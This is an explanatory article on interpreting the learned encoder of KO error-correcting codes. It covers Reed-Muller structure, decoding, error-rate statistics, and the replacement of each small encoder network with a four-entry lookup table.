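# Interpreting learned neural encoders by ablation and lookup tables

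## Background: learned codes, their modules and how performance is measured

An error-correcting code turns a message into a signal from which a receiver can recover the message even after noise distorts the signal. Satellite links, WiFi and mobile phones rely on such codes, which mathematicians and engineers designed by hand for decades. Over the past decade, researchers have also produced codes by training neural networks. Deepcode works on channels where the receiver can send feedback to the sender, TurboAE uses the layout of the classical turbo codes, and *KO codes* (Makkuva, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds small neural networks to the classical Reed-Muller codes.

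Anyone who has the trained network for a learned code can read its parameters and run it, but thousands of numbers do not show why the code works or how it relates to textbook codes. In *Interpreting KO Codes* (2025), Shekhar, Devroye and colleagues asked which parts of one KO code's encoder its performance depends on, and whether a small table can replace such a part. Answering either question requires measuring performance, which takes more care than one might expect.

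### From message bits to received signal

The message is a string of k bits. An encoder turns it into a codeword of n numbers, the channel disturbs those numbers, and a decoder estimates the k bits from the numbers it receives. The ratio k/n is the rate of the code.

Coding theorists usually compare codes on the additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN) channel. The receiver gets y = x + z, where x is the codeword and each entry of z is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

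A sender with unlimited power could overcome the noise by transmitting very large numbers, so researchers compare codes under a power limit, typically an average squared value of 1 per transmitted number. A codeword of +1s and −1s always meets this limit, but an encoder with arbitrary real outputs needs a final step, called power normalisation, to rescale them. With signal power 1 and noise variance σ², the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is −10 log₁₀ σ². Signal and noise have equal power at 0 dB, and the noise has about half the signal's power at 3 dB.

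If a sender transmits one bit as +1 or −1 at 0 dB and the receiver decides by the sign of the received value, the receiver is wrong about 16% of the time. If the sender repeats the symbol three times and the receiver adds the three values before taking the sign, the error falls to about 4%, but this takes three times as many symbols. Better codes use the extra symbols more effectively by making each one depend on several message bits. Many papers plot results against Eb/N0, the energy per message bit relative to the noise density, so that a low-rate code doesn't look better merely because it sends more symbols per message bit.

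The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of message bits that the decoder gets wrong. The block error rate (BLER), also called the frame or codeword error rate, is the fraction of messages with at least one wrong bit. A wrong k-bit message has between 1 and k wrong bits, so the BER lies between BLER/k and BLER.

Maximum-likelihood decoding picks the codeword most likely to have produced the received signal, which gives the lowest BLER for a given set of equally likely codewords. On the AWGN channel, this is the codeword nearest to the received signal. With 4 message bits there are 16 candidates to check, but with 37 there are about 137 billion, so practical decoders avoid checking them all. BER therefore depends on both the encoder and the decoder, and a good encoder can have a high BER when paired with a decoder that does not suit it.

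### Networks that learn to encode and decode together

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and usually passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 32 units and one output has 64 + 32 weights and 32 + 1 biases, for a total of 129 parameters. The network's activations are the values that pass through it as it processes an input, so they change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

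Training starts with random parameters and a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The BER is a poor loss because it only counts right and wrong decisions. A tiny change in a parameter usually changes no decisions, so the BER usually gives the training procedure no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Learned codes mostly use binary cross-entropy instead. If the decoder outputs a probability v that a bit is 1 and the true bit is u, the loss is −u log v − (1 − u) log(1 − v). The loss is 0.11 when the decoder assigns the correct value a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it assigns a probability of 0.1.

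Low cross-entropy usually goes with a low BER but does not guarantee it. A decoder that assigns a probability of 0.51 to the correct value of every bit makes no errors, yet its loss is 0.67. A decoder that assigns 0.99 to the correct value for 99 bits out of 100, and 0.01 for the remaining bit, has a lower loss of 0.06 but a BER of 1%.

*End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (Elfikky, Rezki and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of learning encoder and decoder together to O'Shea and Hoydis, who treated the whole link as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input at its output. The channel is a layer without parameters between the encoder and the decoder. Because it only adds z to x, a small change in x produces an equal change in y, and the gradient can pass from the decoder back into the encoder. The two networks adapt to each other, which is convenient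 for training but makes it hard to determine later what each contributes.

A decomposition of the loss helps here. Mulgund, Shekhar and colleagues, in *Evaluating interpretations of deep-learned error-correcting codes*, write the expected cross-entropy for message bit Uᵢ, received signal Y and decoder output g(Y)ᵢ as

E[D(P(Uᵢ | Y) ‖ g(Y)ᵢ)] + H(Uᵢ | Y),

averaged over the message bits. The term with D, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities lie from the true ones, and it vanishes for a perfect decoder. The conditional entropy H is the uncertainty about the bit that remains given the received signal, and it depends only on the encoder and the channel. So if someone alters an encoder, keeps the old decoder and finds a higher loss, there are two possible causes: the new signal carries less information about the message, or the decoder is applying probabilities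 that fitted the old signal. Retraining the decoder is the obvious way to tell them apart, though training may of course stop short of the best decoder.

### Swapping parts and writing tables

A module is a part of a network that has its own inputs and outputs and that an experimenter can take out and replace. Ablation means removing a module, or replacing it with something simpler, and measuring how performance changes.

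Codes are unusually convenient to interpret because coding theory already offers simpler components to compare with the learned ones. In many other applications of neural networks, it is hard to say what the simpler thing should be. Mulgund and colleagues describe a code as two components, an encoder and a decoder, that solve a task in an environment, the channel. Coding theory has well-understood encoders and decoders, and when a learned code's architecture imitates a classical code, its inner modules often have classical counterparts too. Test data are also easy to produce, because a computer can generate as many random messages and as much noise as the experiment needs, and the correct answer is always the original message.

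Ninkovic and Vukobratovic (2025), in *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training*, give a case small enough to check completely. They trained an encoder and decoder for 4-bit messages and codewords of seven ±1 symbols, on a channel that flips each symbol with a fixed probability instead of adding Gaussian noise. The classical rival is the Hamming(7,4) code, which is optimal at this size. They then tried all four pairings of learned or Hamming codewords with the trained or the maximum-likelihood decoder, and the BLER was practically the same in each. (The trained decoder can read Hamming codewords only if someone first matches the two codes up.)

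The 16 learned codewords explain the result because they form a coset of the Hamming code, which is the Hamming code with the same positions flipped in every codeword. From any learned codeword, seven others differ in three positions, seven in four and one in all seven, as in the Hamming code. The pairings alone would have shown that the learned code was as good as the Hamming code, but not that the two were the same up to those flips.

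That encoder is small enough to write as a lookup table, a list with one stored output for each of finitely many inputs. Sixteen rows cover every message, so the table is exact. A table for a code with 37 message bits would need 137 billion rows, which is too many to serve as an explanation. Tables are still useful for individual modules, because a module with two inputs that are each +1 or −1 needs only four rows, however many parameters it has.

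A finite table cannot list every input to a module that accepts any real number. If the inputs that reach the module in practice cluster around a few values, however, a cluster table can approximate the module by storing one output per cluster. Its accuracy depends on how tight the clusters are and how steeply the module's output changes within them.

### The same performance from different outputs

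A replacement can be judged by its task performance or its fidelity, and the two can give different results. Task performance is how well the altered system does its job, which for a code means its BER at a given SNR. Fidelity is how closely the replacement reproduces the original's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists common fidelity scores, including accuracy, mean squared error and correlation, all computed between the replacement's outputs and those of the original model.

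In a made-up example, a module takes two inputs, each ±1, and the next step transmits only the sign of the module's output. The module's replacement multiplies the two inputs.

| Inputs | Original output | Replacement output | Transmitted symbol, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.8 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1 | −2.1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1.6 | 1 | +1 |

The replacement gives a different number on every input, but the BER is identical at every SNR because the difference disappears before transmission and the encoder as a whole behaves as before. In the Hamming example, the transmitted codewords do differ, but a decoder that accounts for the flips has the same error rate.

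A replacement can also match a network's outputs closely and still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula's R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for (1 is perfect), was 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the real costs. Against the real costs, the network itself scored 0.87, and a linear formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The high-fidelity replacement was therefore less accurate than a simple model fitted without the network. The 8% of variation in the network's outputs that the formula missed apparently included much of what made the network accurate.

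Research on learned codes tends to focus on task performance. *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code* (2024) defines an interpretable model as a set of succinct expressions for the encoder and decoder whose BER closely resembles Deepcode's. That standard is sensible for an engineer who wants a simpler code, but meeting it is weaker evidence about what the original network computes. For example, one of Mulgund and colleagues' simplified encoders for TurboAE has a lower BER than the learned encoder but disagrees with it on some inputs.

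### How many errors make a measurement

A simulated BER is an estimate from a finite sample. *Minimum-Variance Importance-Sampling Bernoulli Estimator for Fast Simulation of Linear Block Codes* (Romano and Ciuonzo, 2013) gives its relative error as about 1/√(PN) for N trials, if errors are independent and occur with a small probability P. PN is the expected number of errors, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many errors the simulation has collected. A hundred errors give a relative error of 10%, and collecting that many at a BER of 0.00001 takes about ten million bits.

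That 10% is one standard deviation. Hamkins (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates Observed in Coded Communications Systems*, calculates that after 100 independent errors the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.22 times the observed rate. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 385 errors.

Bit errors in a coded system are not independent, however, because a decoding failure tends to leave several wrong bits in the same block. Hamkins replaces the number of errors with an effective number, (ΣBᵢ)² / ΣBᵢ², where Bᵢ is the number of wrong bits in block i. This equals the number of failed blocks if they all contain equally many wrong bits, and any variation lowers it. In his simulation of a turbo code, the first 13 failed blocks contained 59 wrong bits in total, and the 14th contained 144. By his formula, these 203 bit errors count as fewer than two independent errors.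 The simulation had to run until 2,048 blocks had failed, more than five times as long as for the BLER, to estimate the BER with equal certainty.

It is easy to treat bit errors as independent by mistake. *Spectral-Aligned Pruning for Universal Error-Correcting Code Transformers* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of 98.8 million bits with 101 failed blocks and 302 wrong bits. Its 95% intervals are roughly ±20% for the BLER and ±11% for the BER. Treating the 302 bit errors as independent gives the narrower interval. Hamkins's argument implies that the BER cannot be known more precisely than the BLER, so its interval should be at least ±20%.

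An ablation compares two such estimates, so the comparison carries the uncertainty of both. With 100 independent errors on each side, two equally good encoders can easily differ by a quarter in measured BER. A few dozen failed blocks are enough to show a tenfold increase after a module is removed, but the strength of a finding that the BER stayed the same depends on how many errors were counted. Running both encoders on the same messages and the same noise makes the comparison more precise, because much of the random variation is then common to both.

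## How the KO encoder adds neural networks to a Reed-Muller code

The KO encoder keeps the whole layout of a Reed-Muller code, a type of code that dates from 1954, and training adjusts one operation in it. Makkuva and colleagues started from the classical code because networks with no structure borrowed from coding theory tend to learn codes that are worse than repeating each message bit.

### The Plotkin construction

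The operation, called the Plotkin construction, joins two binary codewords u and v of equal length into one codeword of twice the length, (u, u ⊕ v). Here ⊕ is XOR, which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

A Reed-Muller code RM(m, r) has a size m and an order r. Its codewords are all the words (u, u ⊕ v) with u from RM(m−1, r) and v from RM(m−1, r−1). The recursion ends at RM(m, 0), which repeats a single bit 2^m times, and at RM(m, m), which has as many message bits as positions, so every binary word is a codeword.

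RM(2,1) is small enough to work out by hand. Here u comes from RM(1,1), which encodes the bits m₁ and m₂ as (m₁, m₁ ⊕ m₂), and v comes from RM(1,0), which encodes m₃ as (m₃, m₃). Joining them gives

(m₁, m₁ ⊕ m₂, m₁ ⊕ m₃, m₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ m₃).

The message 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. Since m₁ appears in all four positions and m₂ and m₃ appear in two each, every codeword has an even number of 1s. Any two codewords therefore differ in at least two positions, so a receiver can detect a single flipped bit but not locate it.

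A code's minimum distance is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. If the codes for u and v have minimum distances dᵤ and dᵥ, the joined code's minimum distance is the smaller of 2dᵤ and dᵥ. When two joined codewords share the same v, each difference between their u parts appears in both halves, so they differ in at least 2dᵤ positions. When their v parts differ, exactly one of the two halves differs at each position where the v parts do, so the codewords differ in at least dᵥ positions.

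The code RM(m, r) has length 2^m, minimum distance 2^(m−r) and dimension (number of message bits) C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, r), where the C(m, i) are binomial coefficients. RM(8, 2) therefore has length 256, minimum distance 64 and dimension 1 + 8 + 28 = 37.

Unrolling the recursion for RM(8,2) gives a lopsided tree. At the bottom, the encoder turns four message bits into a codeword of RM(2,2). It then joins this codeword with a first-order codeword of the same length, joins the result with a longer first-order codeword, and so on through six stages. The following list numbers each stage by the size of the code it produces, from the last stage to the first.

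| Stage | Source of v | Message bits in v | Pairs of values joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | RM(7,1) | 8 | 128 |
| 7 | RM(6,1) | 7 | 64 |
| 6 | RM(5,1) | 6 | 32 |
| 5 | RM(4,1) | 5 | 16 |
| 4 | RM(3,1) | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | RM(2,1) | 3 | 4 |

The v words carry 33 message bits, and the four in RM(2,2) bring the total to 37.

### One small network per stage

A transmitter usually sends bit 0 as +1 and bit 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication, because equal signs multiply to +1 and different signs to −1. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the signs of the message bits, the RM(2,1) codeword above is (s₁, s₁s₂, s₁s₃, s₁s₂s₃), and the Plotkin construction is (u, u·v), where u·v is the position-by-position product.

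The KO encoder changes this to

(u, u·v + g̃ᵢ(u, v)),

where g̃ᵢ is a neural network that takes two numbers and returns one. Each of the stages 3 to 8 has its own network and applies it separately at every position, so g̃₈ runs 128 times per message with the same parameters. If u = 1 and v = −1 at some position, and the network returns 0.3 (an invented value), the encoder writes −0.7 where the Reed-Muller encoder would write −1. The first half of the output, u, passes through unchanged.

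The product also settles what the operation should mean for numbers other than ±1, for which XOR has no definition. Such numbers soon appear. At stage 3 both inputs are still ±1, but half of that stage's outputs include a contribution from g̃₃, so from stage 4 onwards u can be any real number. The other input stays ±1 throughout, because v always comes from an ordinary first-order Reed-Muller code. Shekhar and colleagues relied on this when they plotted each network as just two curves, one for v = +1 and one for v = −1. (Makkuva and colleagues number the networks from the top of the tree, so their g̃₁ is g̃₈ here.)

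The first four of the codeword's 256 positions pass through no network, the last four pass through all six in succession, and the average position passes through three. A change to g̃₃ can therefore alter the inputs of every later network, whereas a change to g̃₈ affects only the second half of the final codeword, apart from the rescaling described below.

Each g̃ᵢ has two inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and one output. Counting the weights and then the biases of each layer gives

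(2·32 + 32) + (32·32 + 32) + (32·32 + 32) + (32·1 + 1) = 96 + 1,056 + 1,056 + 33 = 2,241.

Six such networks have 13,446 parameters in total, which is a lot given that each takes only two numbers as input, one of which is always ±1. Shekhar and colleagues later replaced each network with a table of four constants.

If every g̃ᵢ returned zero, the encoder would be exactly RM(8,2). Makkuva and colleagues therefore initialized the weights randomly with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so that the networks' outputs started close to zero and the system began at roughly Reed-Muller performance. The trained networks' outputs are thus learned corrections to the classical code.

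### Dumer's decoder and its learned version

Dumer's recursive decoder follows the tree from the top down and decides one branch at a time, so it doesn't have to check all 137 billion codewords of RM(8,2). Its running time grows as n log n, where n is the code length.

The decoder works with log-likelihood ratios. To compute one for a received value, take the ratio of the value's probability if the bit were 0 to its probability if the bit were 1, then take the logarithm. A positive log-likelihood ratio favours 0, and a larger magnitude means stronger evidence. On the AWGN channel with ±1 signals, the log-likelihood ratio for a received value y is 2y/σ².

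Suppose that a and b are the ratios for one position of u and the matching position of u ⊕ v. The XOR of those two bits is the bit of v, and the evidence about it is

LSE(a, b) = log((1 + e^(a+b)) / (e^a + e^b)).

With a = 2 and b = −0.5, this gives about −0.38. The two bits probably differ, so v is probably 1, but the evidence is weaker than either of the two original ratios. The decoder collects these values for all positions of v and picks the first-order codeword that fits them best. RM(7,1) has only 256 candidates, and a fast transform can search them quickly.

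Once the decoder has v̂, its estimate of v, it can combine the two noisy copies of u as a + (−1)^v̂ · b. In the example, v̂ = 1 gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is stronger evidence than a alone. The procedure then repeats on u until it reaches RM(2,2). The scheme's weakness is that the decoder never revisits a decision. If v̂ is wrong at this position, the sum is 1.5 instead of 2.5, and a wrong codeword for v spoils the evidence in this way at many positions.

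The KO decoder adds two networks at each stage, one to each of these formulas. For received halves y₁ and y₂, it computes

y_v = LSE(y₁, y₂) + f̃(y₁, y₂) for decoding v, and

y_u = y₁ + (−1)^v̂ · y₂ + f̃′(y₁, y₂, y_v, v̂) for decoding u.

Both networks have the same hidden layers as g̃ᵢ. By the same count as before, the two-input network has 2,241 parameters and the four-input network has 2,305. The twelve decoder networks have 27,276 parameters in total, about twice as many as the learned encoder.

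Gradient descent also needs every step to respond smoothly to small changes, but picking the best codeword can change the output abruptly. Makkuva and colleagues therefore replaced it at the ends of the branches with a soft version that returns a degree of confidence for each message bit. The KO decoder works directly on the received values instead of likelihood ratios, so it needs no separate estimate of the noise level.

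### Joint training and power normalisation

Makkuva and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder alternately, using cross-entropy loss. In each of 2,000 rounds, they updated the decoder 500 times with the encoder fixed, then the encoder 50 times with the decoder fixed, using batches of 50,000 messages. The SNR was −5 dB for decoder updates and −3 dB for encoder updates. Updating the decoder more often makes sense because the encoder can only learn something useful from a decoder that has adapted to its latest signals.

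The last step of encoding is power normalisation, which RM(8,2) does not need. KO codewords have different norms after stage 8, so the encoder divides each one by its norm to give them all the same power.

For example, the four-symbol word (1, 1, 1, 1) already has average power 1, so the encoder leaves it unchanged. The word (1, 1, 1.5, 0.5) has a squared length of 4.5 instead of 4, so the encoder multiplies it by √(4/4.5), or about 0.94. Its first symbol is therefore sent as 0.94, even though no network modified it. In KO(8,2), every transmitted symbol likewise depends on the whole message, at least through the common scaling factor.

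This factor made it harder for Shekhar and colleagues to write down a decoder by hand. It depends on the message that the decoder is trying to find, so knowing all six functions g̃ᵢ is not enough to invert the stages one by one. The factor doesn't complicate encoding, because anyone who computes the codeword can also compute its length.

### The gain over Reed-Muller codes in 2021

On the AWGN channel, KO(8,2) had a lower BER and BLER than RM(8,2) with Dumer's decoder. KO(9,2), with 46 message bits and 512 symbols, also beat RM(9,2). Makkuva and colleagues had not expected the gain in BLER, since their loss is a surrogate for the BER. The advantage persisted without retraining on two channels not used in training, one with random fading and one with occasional bursts of extra noise. However, decoding took 550,644 operations, compared with 11,268 for the classical decoder, though the team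 had not tried to optimise this.

The comparison is with Reed-Muller codes under Dumer's decoder, and the result depends on that choice of decoder. For the smaller KO(6,1), Makkuva and colleagues also tried optimal decoding, and the learned code only equalled RM(6,1). Shekhar and colleagues compared KO(8,2) with published results for RM(8,2) under recursive projection-aggregation, a stronger decoder that comes close to maximum likelihood. The classical code with that decoder did better than the complete KO system. So KO(8,2) suits a fast, branch-by-branch decoder better than RM(8,2) does, but it does not show that RM(8,2) is a poor set of codewords.

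The learned decoder alone cannot explain KO's gain either, so the changed signals must contribute. Shekhar and colleagues retrained the decoder for the ordinary RM(8,2) encoder and found no benefit over Dumer's decoder, which they argue is already optimal within its recursive scheme.

Makkuva and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to the encoder's nonlinear mapping from message bits directly to real-valued symbols. They tested this by removing nonlinearity and real values one at a time. A nonlinear encoder restricted to two-valued codewords performed close to RM(8,2), with slight gains at high SNR, and a linear encoder with real-valued codewords performed almost identically to RM(8,2). Only the combination gave the full gain, which is good evidence that both properties are necessary. But each restriction applies to the entire encoder, so these tests cannot show which of the six networks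 are responsible. Shekhar and colleagues addressed that question by restoring the learned modules stage by stage.

The 2021 paper also compares the distances between codewords in RM(8,2) and KO(8,2). The number of positions where two different RM(8,2) codewords differ can take only ten values, from 64 to 256, so a histogram of these distances consists of a few spikes. The histogram for KO(8,2) is smooth and closely resembles that of a Gaussian codebook, in which every entry of every codeword is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Such codebooks are optimal for very long codes but have no efficient decoder. The paper suggests that training produced a similar codebook that can still be decoded quickly.

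The resemblance is striking, but I would not put much weight on it as an explanation.

 

When Shekhar and colleagues replaced the networks at stages 7 and 8 with two small tables of random constants, the histogram had a similar shape, but the typical distance was smaller. They also trained a small code, KO(4,2), to maximise the mean squared distance between codewords, but got nothing better than RM(4,2). For codewords of n symbols with average power 1, the mean squared distance between two randomly chosen codewords is 2n − 2‖c̄‖², where c̄ is the average of all the codewords. In a Reed-Muller code with ±1 symbols that average is zero, so the code already reaches the maximum of 2n, and training for this goal could not improve on it.

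The pattern of decoding errors is more closely tied to the decoder. A block fails at the first branch that the decoder gets wrong, so the BLER is the sum, over the branches, of the probability that the first mistake happens there. With RM(8,2), a disproportionate share comes from the RM(7,1) branch, which the decoder handles first and with the weakest evidence. With KO(8,2), the decoder makes far fewer first mistakes in that branch and somewhat more in the others, and the BLER is lower overall. Coding theorists had previously tried to balance the branches by hand, but here the balance emerged from training. This describes where the gain occurs but doesn't explain how the particular values of g̃ᵢ produce it.

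### Later KO codes

In 2024, Srivastava and Banerjee published Dense KO codes, which use more densely connected networks. According to Shekhar and colleagues, this cut the number of parameters by about half and made training faster. Lookup tables later achieved a much larger saving for the encoder, but they describe a network that has already been trained, whereas Dense KO networks still need training.

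The original design works less well above order 2, where KO codes often fail to beat Reed-Muller codes. Srivastava and Banerjee (2025), in *HiKO*, first tried extending the decoder directly to order 3, but one version stayed at a BER of about 0.22 across the SNRs they tested. They eventually solved this by training two small codes, KO(4,3) and KO(4,2), copying their networks into the matching places in the larger tree, and freezing those networks at first while the new ones learned. They also gave each stage a trainable factor that scales the classical term u ⊕ v.

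At 0 dB, HiKO(8,3) had a BER of 0.00059, against 0.00084 for RM(8,3). At −1 dB, HiKO(9,3) had 0.00010 against 0.00025. Overall, the gains were 0.1 to 0.3 dB at a BER of 0.0001. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because each measurement used only ten million message bits. For the order-4 code of length 256 at 3 dB, the BERs of 0.000285 and 0.000349 mean about 2,850 and 3,490 wrong bits. If a failed block typically contains 30 wrong bits, those are only about 95 and 116 failed blocks, and chance could fairly easily produce a gap that size.

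The encoder is also harder to interpret at higher orders. In a third-order code, v comes from a second-order KO code, so it too can take any real value, and two curves no longer fully describe a network. Shekhar and colleagues developed their method for second-order codes and leave its extension to higher orders as an open question.

*DeepPolar* (2024) starts from polar codes, a family closely related to Reed-Muller codes, and uses networks that combine 16 or 32 values at once instead of two. Its code outperforms KO(8,2) at an SNR of −2 dB with the same 37 message bits and 256 symbols. But a lookup table for one of its networks would be far larger. With 16 inputs, the table would need 65,536 rows even if every input were ±1, while a KO network with two such inputs needs only four.

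## From clustered activations to a table of four constants

Shekhar and colleagues turned each network g̃ᵢ into a table by recording which inputs reach it and keeping only its output at four points.

### Recording the inputs to each network

The experimenter runs the encoder on random 37-bit messages and stores the pairs (u, v) that enter g̃ᵢ at every stage. One message produces 252 pairs across the six stages. The recording needs no channel or decoder, and since noise enters only after encoding, the recorded values don't depend on the SNR.

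Since v is binary, each network splits into two functions of a single variable:

g̃ᵢ(u, v) = 1{v = 1} · g̃ᵢ(u, 1) + 1{v = −1} · g̃ᵢ(u, −1).

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Shekhar and colleagues plotted these two functions as curves for each network and marked the recorded inputs on them as black points.

These points gathered tightly around u = 1 and u = −1 rather than spreading along the whole length of the curves. Together with the two values of v, this gives four clusters, around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

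The paper also observes that the outputs of g̃₃ to g̃₆ are tiny compared with ±1, which explains the clustering at stages 4 to 7. The value u starts as ±1, and multiplying it by v cannot change its distance from the nearer of +1 and −1, so only the networks' added outputs can move it away. If each of those four networks returns at most 0.02 in magnitude (an invented figure), then every u that enters stage 7 lies within 0.08 of ±1. During training, the four networks' outputs apparently stayed close to their starting values near zero. The clusters at stages 4 to 7 and the small outputs should therefore be counted as one finding.

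### Four constants in place of 2,241 parameters

The lookup table that replaces g̃ᵢ rounds each input to the nearest cluster centre and returns the network's output at that centre:

ĝᵢ(u, v) = g̃ᵢ(sign(u), sign(v)).

The table has four entries, one for each combination of signs. The rounding applies only inside ĝᵢ. The classical term u·v still uses the actual value of u, so for u = 0.9 and v = −1 the encoder outputs −0.9 + g̃ᵢ(1, −1).

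Each table entry is the network's output at an exact corner, not an average over the recorded points. Once the cluster locations are known, four runs of each network are enough to fill its table, and the random messages serve only to justify the choice of corners. Averaging the outputs within each cluster would give a smaller mean squared error on the recorded inputs, but the difference is slight when the clusters are tight.

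With all six networks replaced, the encoder has 24 constants instead of 13,446 parameters. Encoding a message takes about 540,000 multiplications with the networks (2,144 per run), compared with 252 lookups with the tables. The decoder, which holds about two thirds of the original system's parameters, is still as hard to interpret as before.

Shekhar and colleagues left the decoder's networks unchanged and found the simplified code "almost identical in performance" to the trained KO(8,2). They compared plotted BER curves and did not report how many errors each point was based on. The comparison rules out a large loss, but a difference of 10 or 20% could easily go unnoticed on such a plot or arise by chance.

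The decoder was trained with the original codewords and left unchanged, so if the tables had moved those codewords very far, the BER would probably have risen. It didn't rise noticeably, which suggests that the new codewords are close to the old ones. A direct measurement, such as the average distance between the old and new codewords for the same message, would be better evidence and would take only a few lines of code.

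However, the BER does not test all 24 constants equally. Sixteen of them, those in g̃₃ to g̃₆, are close to zero, so errors in them can hardly affect the signal. This is also why Shekhar and colleagues could later remove those four tables and keep only 8 constants. The result is therefore strong evidence about at most two of the six tables.

A table of four constants also has an equivalent formula, which can be easier to interpret. Any function of two ±1 inputs can take the form

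a + b·u + c·v + d·u·v,

where each coefficient is an average of the four entries with suitable signs. Take an invented table with entries 0.6 at (1, 1), −0.2 at (1, −1), 0.4 at (−1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1). The average of the four is a = 0.2. Counting the entries with v = −1 negatively gives c = (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 − 0)/4 = 0.3, and the same method gives b = 0 and d = 0.1. With the classical term included, the stage writes

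0.2 + 0.3v + 1.1u·v.

The constant 0.2 uses power but carries no information. The term 0.3v sends v directly, whereas a Reed-Muller encoder sends v only as a product with u, so the receiver must compare the two halves of the codeword to learn anything about v. Such a term could make the v branch easier to decode, and the KO decoder does make far fewer first mistakes in the earliest of those branches. The numbers here are invented, so checking whether the learned constants work this way would require their actual values. Shekhar and colleagues list an analytically tractable form of the code as an open problem.

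### How large the error can be

Rounding u to s = ±1 changes the network's output by an amount that depends on two quantities. Let r be the largest distance between a recorded u and its cluster centre, and let L be the steepest slope of the curve between the centre and those inputs. Then

|g̃ᵢ(u, v) − ĝᵢ(u, v)| ≤ L·r.

The input v contributes nothing to the error because it is already exactly ±1.

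Suppose the values of u near 1 range from 0.95 to 1.05, the network returns 0.3 at (1, 1), and the curve's slope never exceeds 0.4 in magnitude in this range. Then r = 0.05 and L = 0.4, so the table's entry of 0.3 is wrong by at most 0.02. At u = 0.95 and v = 1, the original stage writes a value between 1.23 and 1.27, and the table version writes 1.25.

The bound is small if either factor is small enough, so either tight clusters or a flat curve is a reason to trust a table. The invented cases below illustrate this.

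| Inputs | Curve | r | L | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Steep | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Spread out | Flat | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Spread out | Steep | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |

The two reasons depend on different parts of the encoder, so it matters which one applies. The earlier stages determine where the inputs fall, so changing an earlier network can ruin a table that relies on tight clusters. A table that relies on a flat curve still works if its inputs shift along the flat part, because the slope is a property of the network itself. Shekhar and colleagues justify their tables by the clustering and give no slopes.

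Because there is only one real-valued input, the slope is easy to measure by evaluating each curve at a few thousand closely spaced points and taking the steepest step. Multiplying the norms of the four weight matrices and the steepest slope of each nonlinear layer also gives a bound from the weights alone. This bound holds for every possible input but usually greatly overstates the true slope.

When tables replace all six networks, the error from one stage alters the inputs to the next. Suppose that u has an error of at most e when it enters stage i, and that this error does not change its sign. In the second half of the stage's output, the product u·v has the same error as u, because v is ±1, and the table adds at most Lᵢrᵢ. The new error is therefore at most

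e + Lᵢrᵢ.

So in second-order codes, the errors from each stage add rather than multiply. Stage 3 contributes no error because its inputs are exactly ±1. If each of the other five stages contributes at most 0.02, no symbol is off by more than 0.1 before the final rescaling.

For comparison, the channel noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 at −3 dB, the SNR used to train the encoder. An error of 0.1 in each of the 256 symbols would move a codeword by 1.6, while the closest codewords of RM(8,2), sent as ±1s, are 16 apart. Errors of this size could still do some harm if they all pointed towards a neighbouring codeword, so L·r bounds the loss of fidelity but does not directly give a BER.

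The condition on signs also matters because, if u is close to zero, a very small error can change its sign, and the table then returns the constant for the opposite cluster. The resulting error is the difference between two table entries, which may be large even if the original error was tiny. Tight clusters around ±1 prevent this.

### Exact tables and cluster tables

Shekhar and colleagues point out that the table is exact when g̃₈ is the only network in the encoder and ordinary Reed-Muller operations fill the stages below it. In that case, g̃₈ receives only the four inputs (±1, ±1), and the table ĝ₈ lists its output for each of them. Replacing g̃₈ with ĝ₈ therefore leaves the codeword for every message unchanged, so any difference between the two encoders' simulated BERs must come from chance or a programming mistake.

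In the full KO encoder, the inputs to g̃₈ vary, so the same four numbers form a cluster table rather than an exact one. Whether a table is exact therefore depends on both the module and what surrounds it. In the full encoder, only ĝ₃ is exact.

An exact table for the full encoder exists, but it is larger. The design doesn't limit u to particular values after stage 3, but u can take only finitely many once training has fixed the parameters. Two values, ±1, enter stage 3. The first half of each stage's output repeats the input values of u, and the second half contains one value for each pair of u and v, so each stage at most triples the number of possible values.

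| Stage | Possible values of u, at most | Rows in an exact table, at most | Rows in ĝᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 36 | 4 |
| 6 | 54 | 108 | 4 |
| 7 | 162 | 324 | 4 |
| 8 | 486 | 972 | 4 |

At most 1,456 rows would therefore reproduce all six networks perfectly, using about a ninth as many numbers as the networks have parameters. Nobody would learn much from reading 972 rows for g̃₈. The shorter table is an interpretation because of the claim that those rows fall into four groups, with nearly equal outputs within each group. One can check this claim completely by working up from stage 3 and listing every possible input, without drawing random messages.

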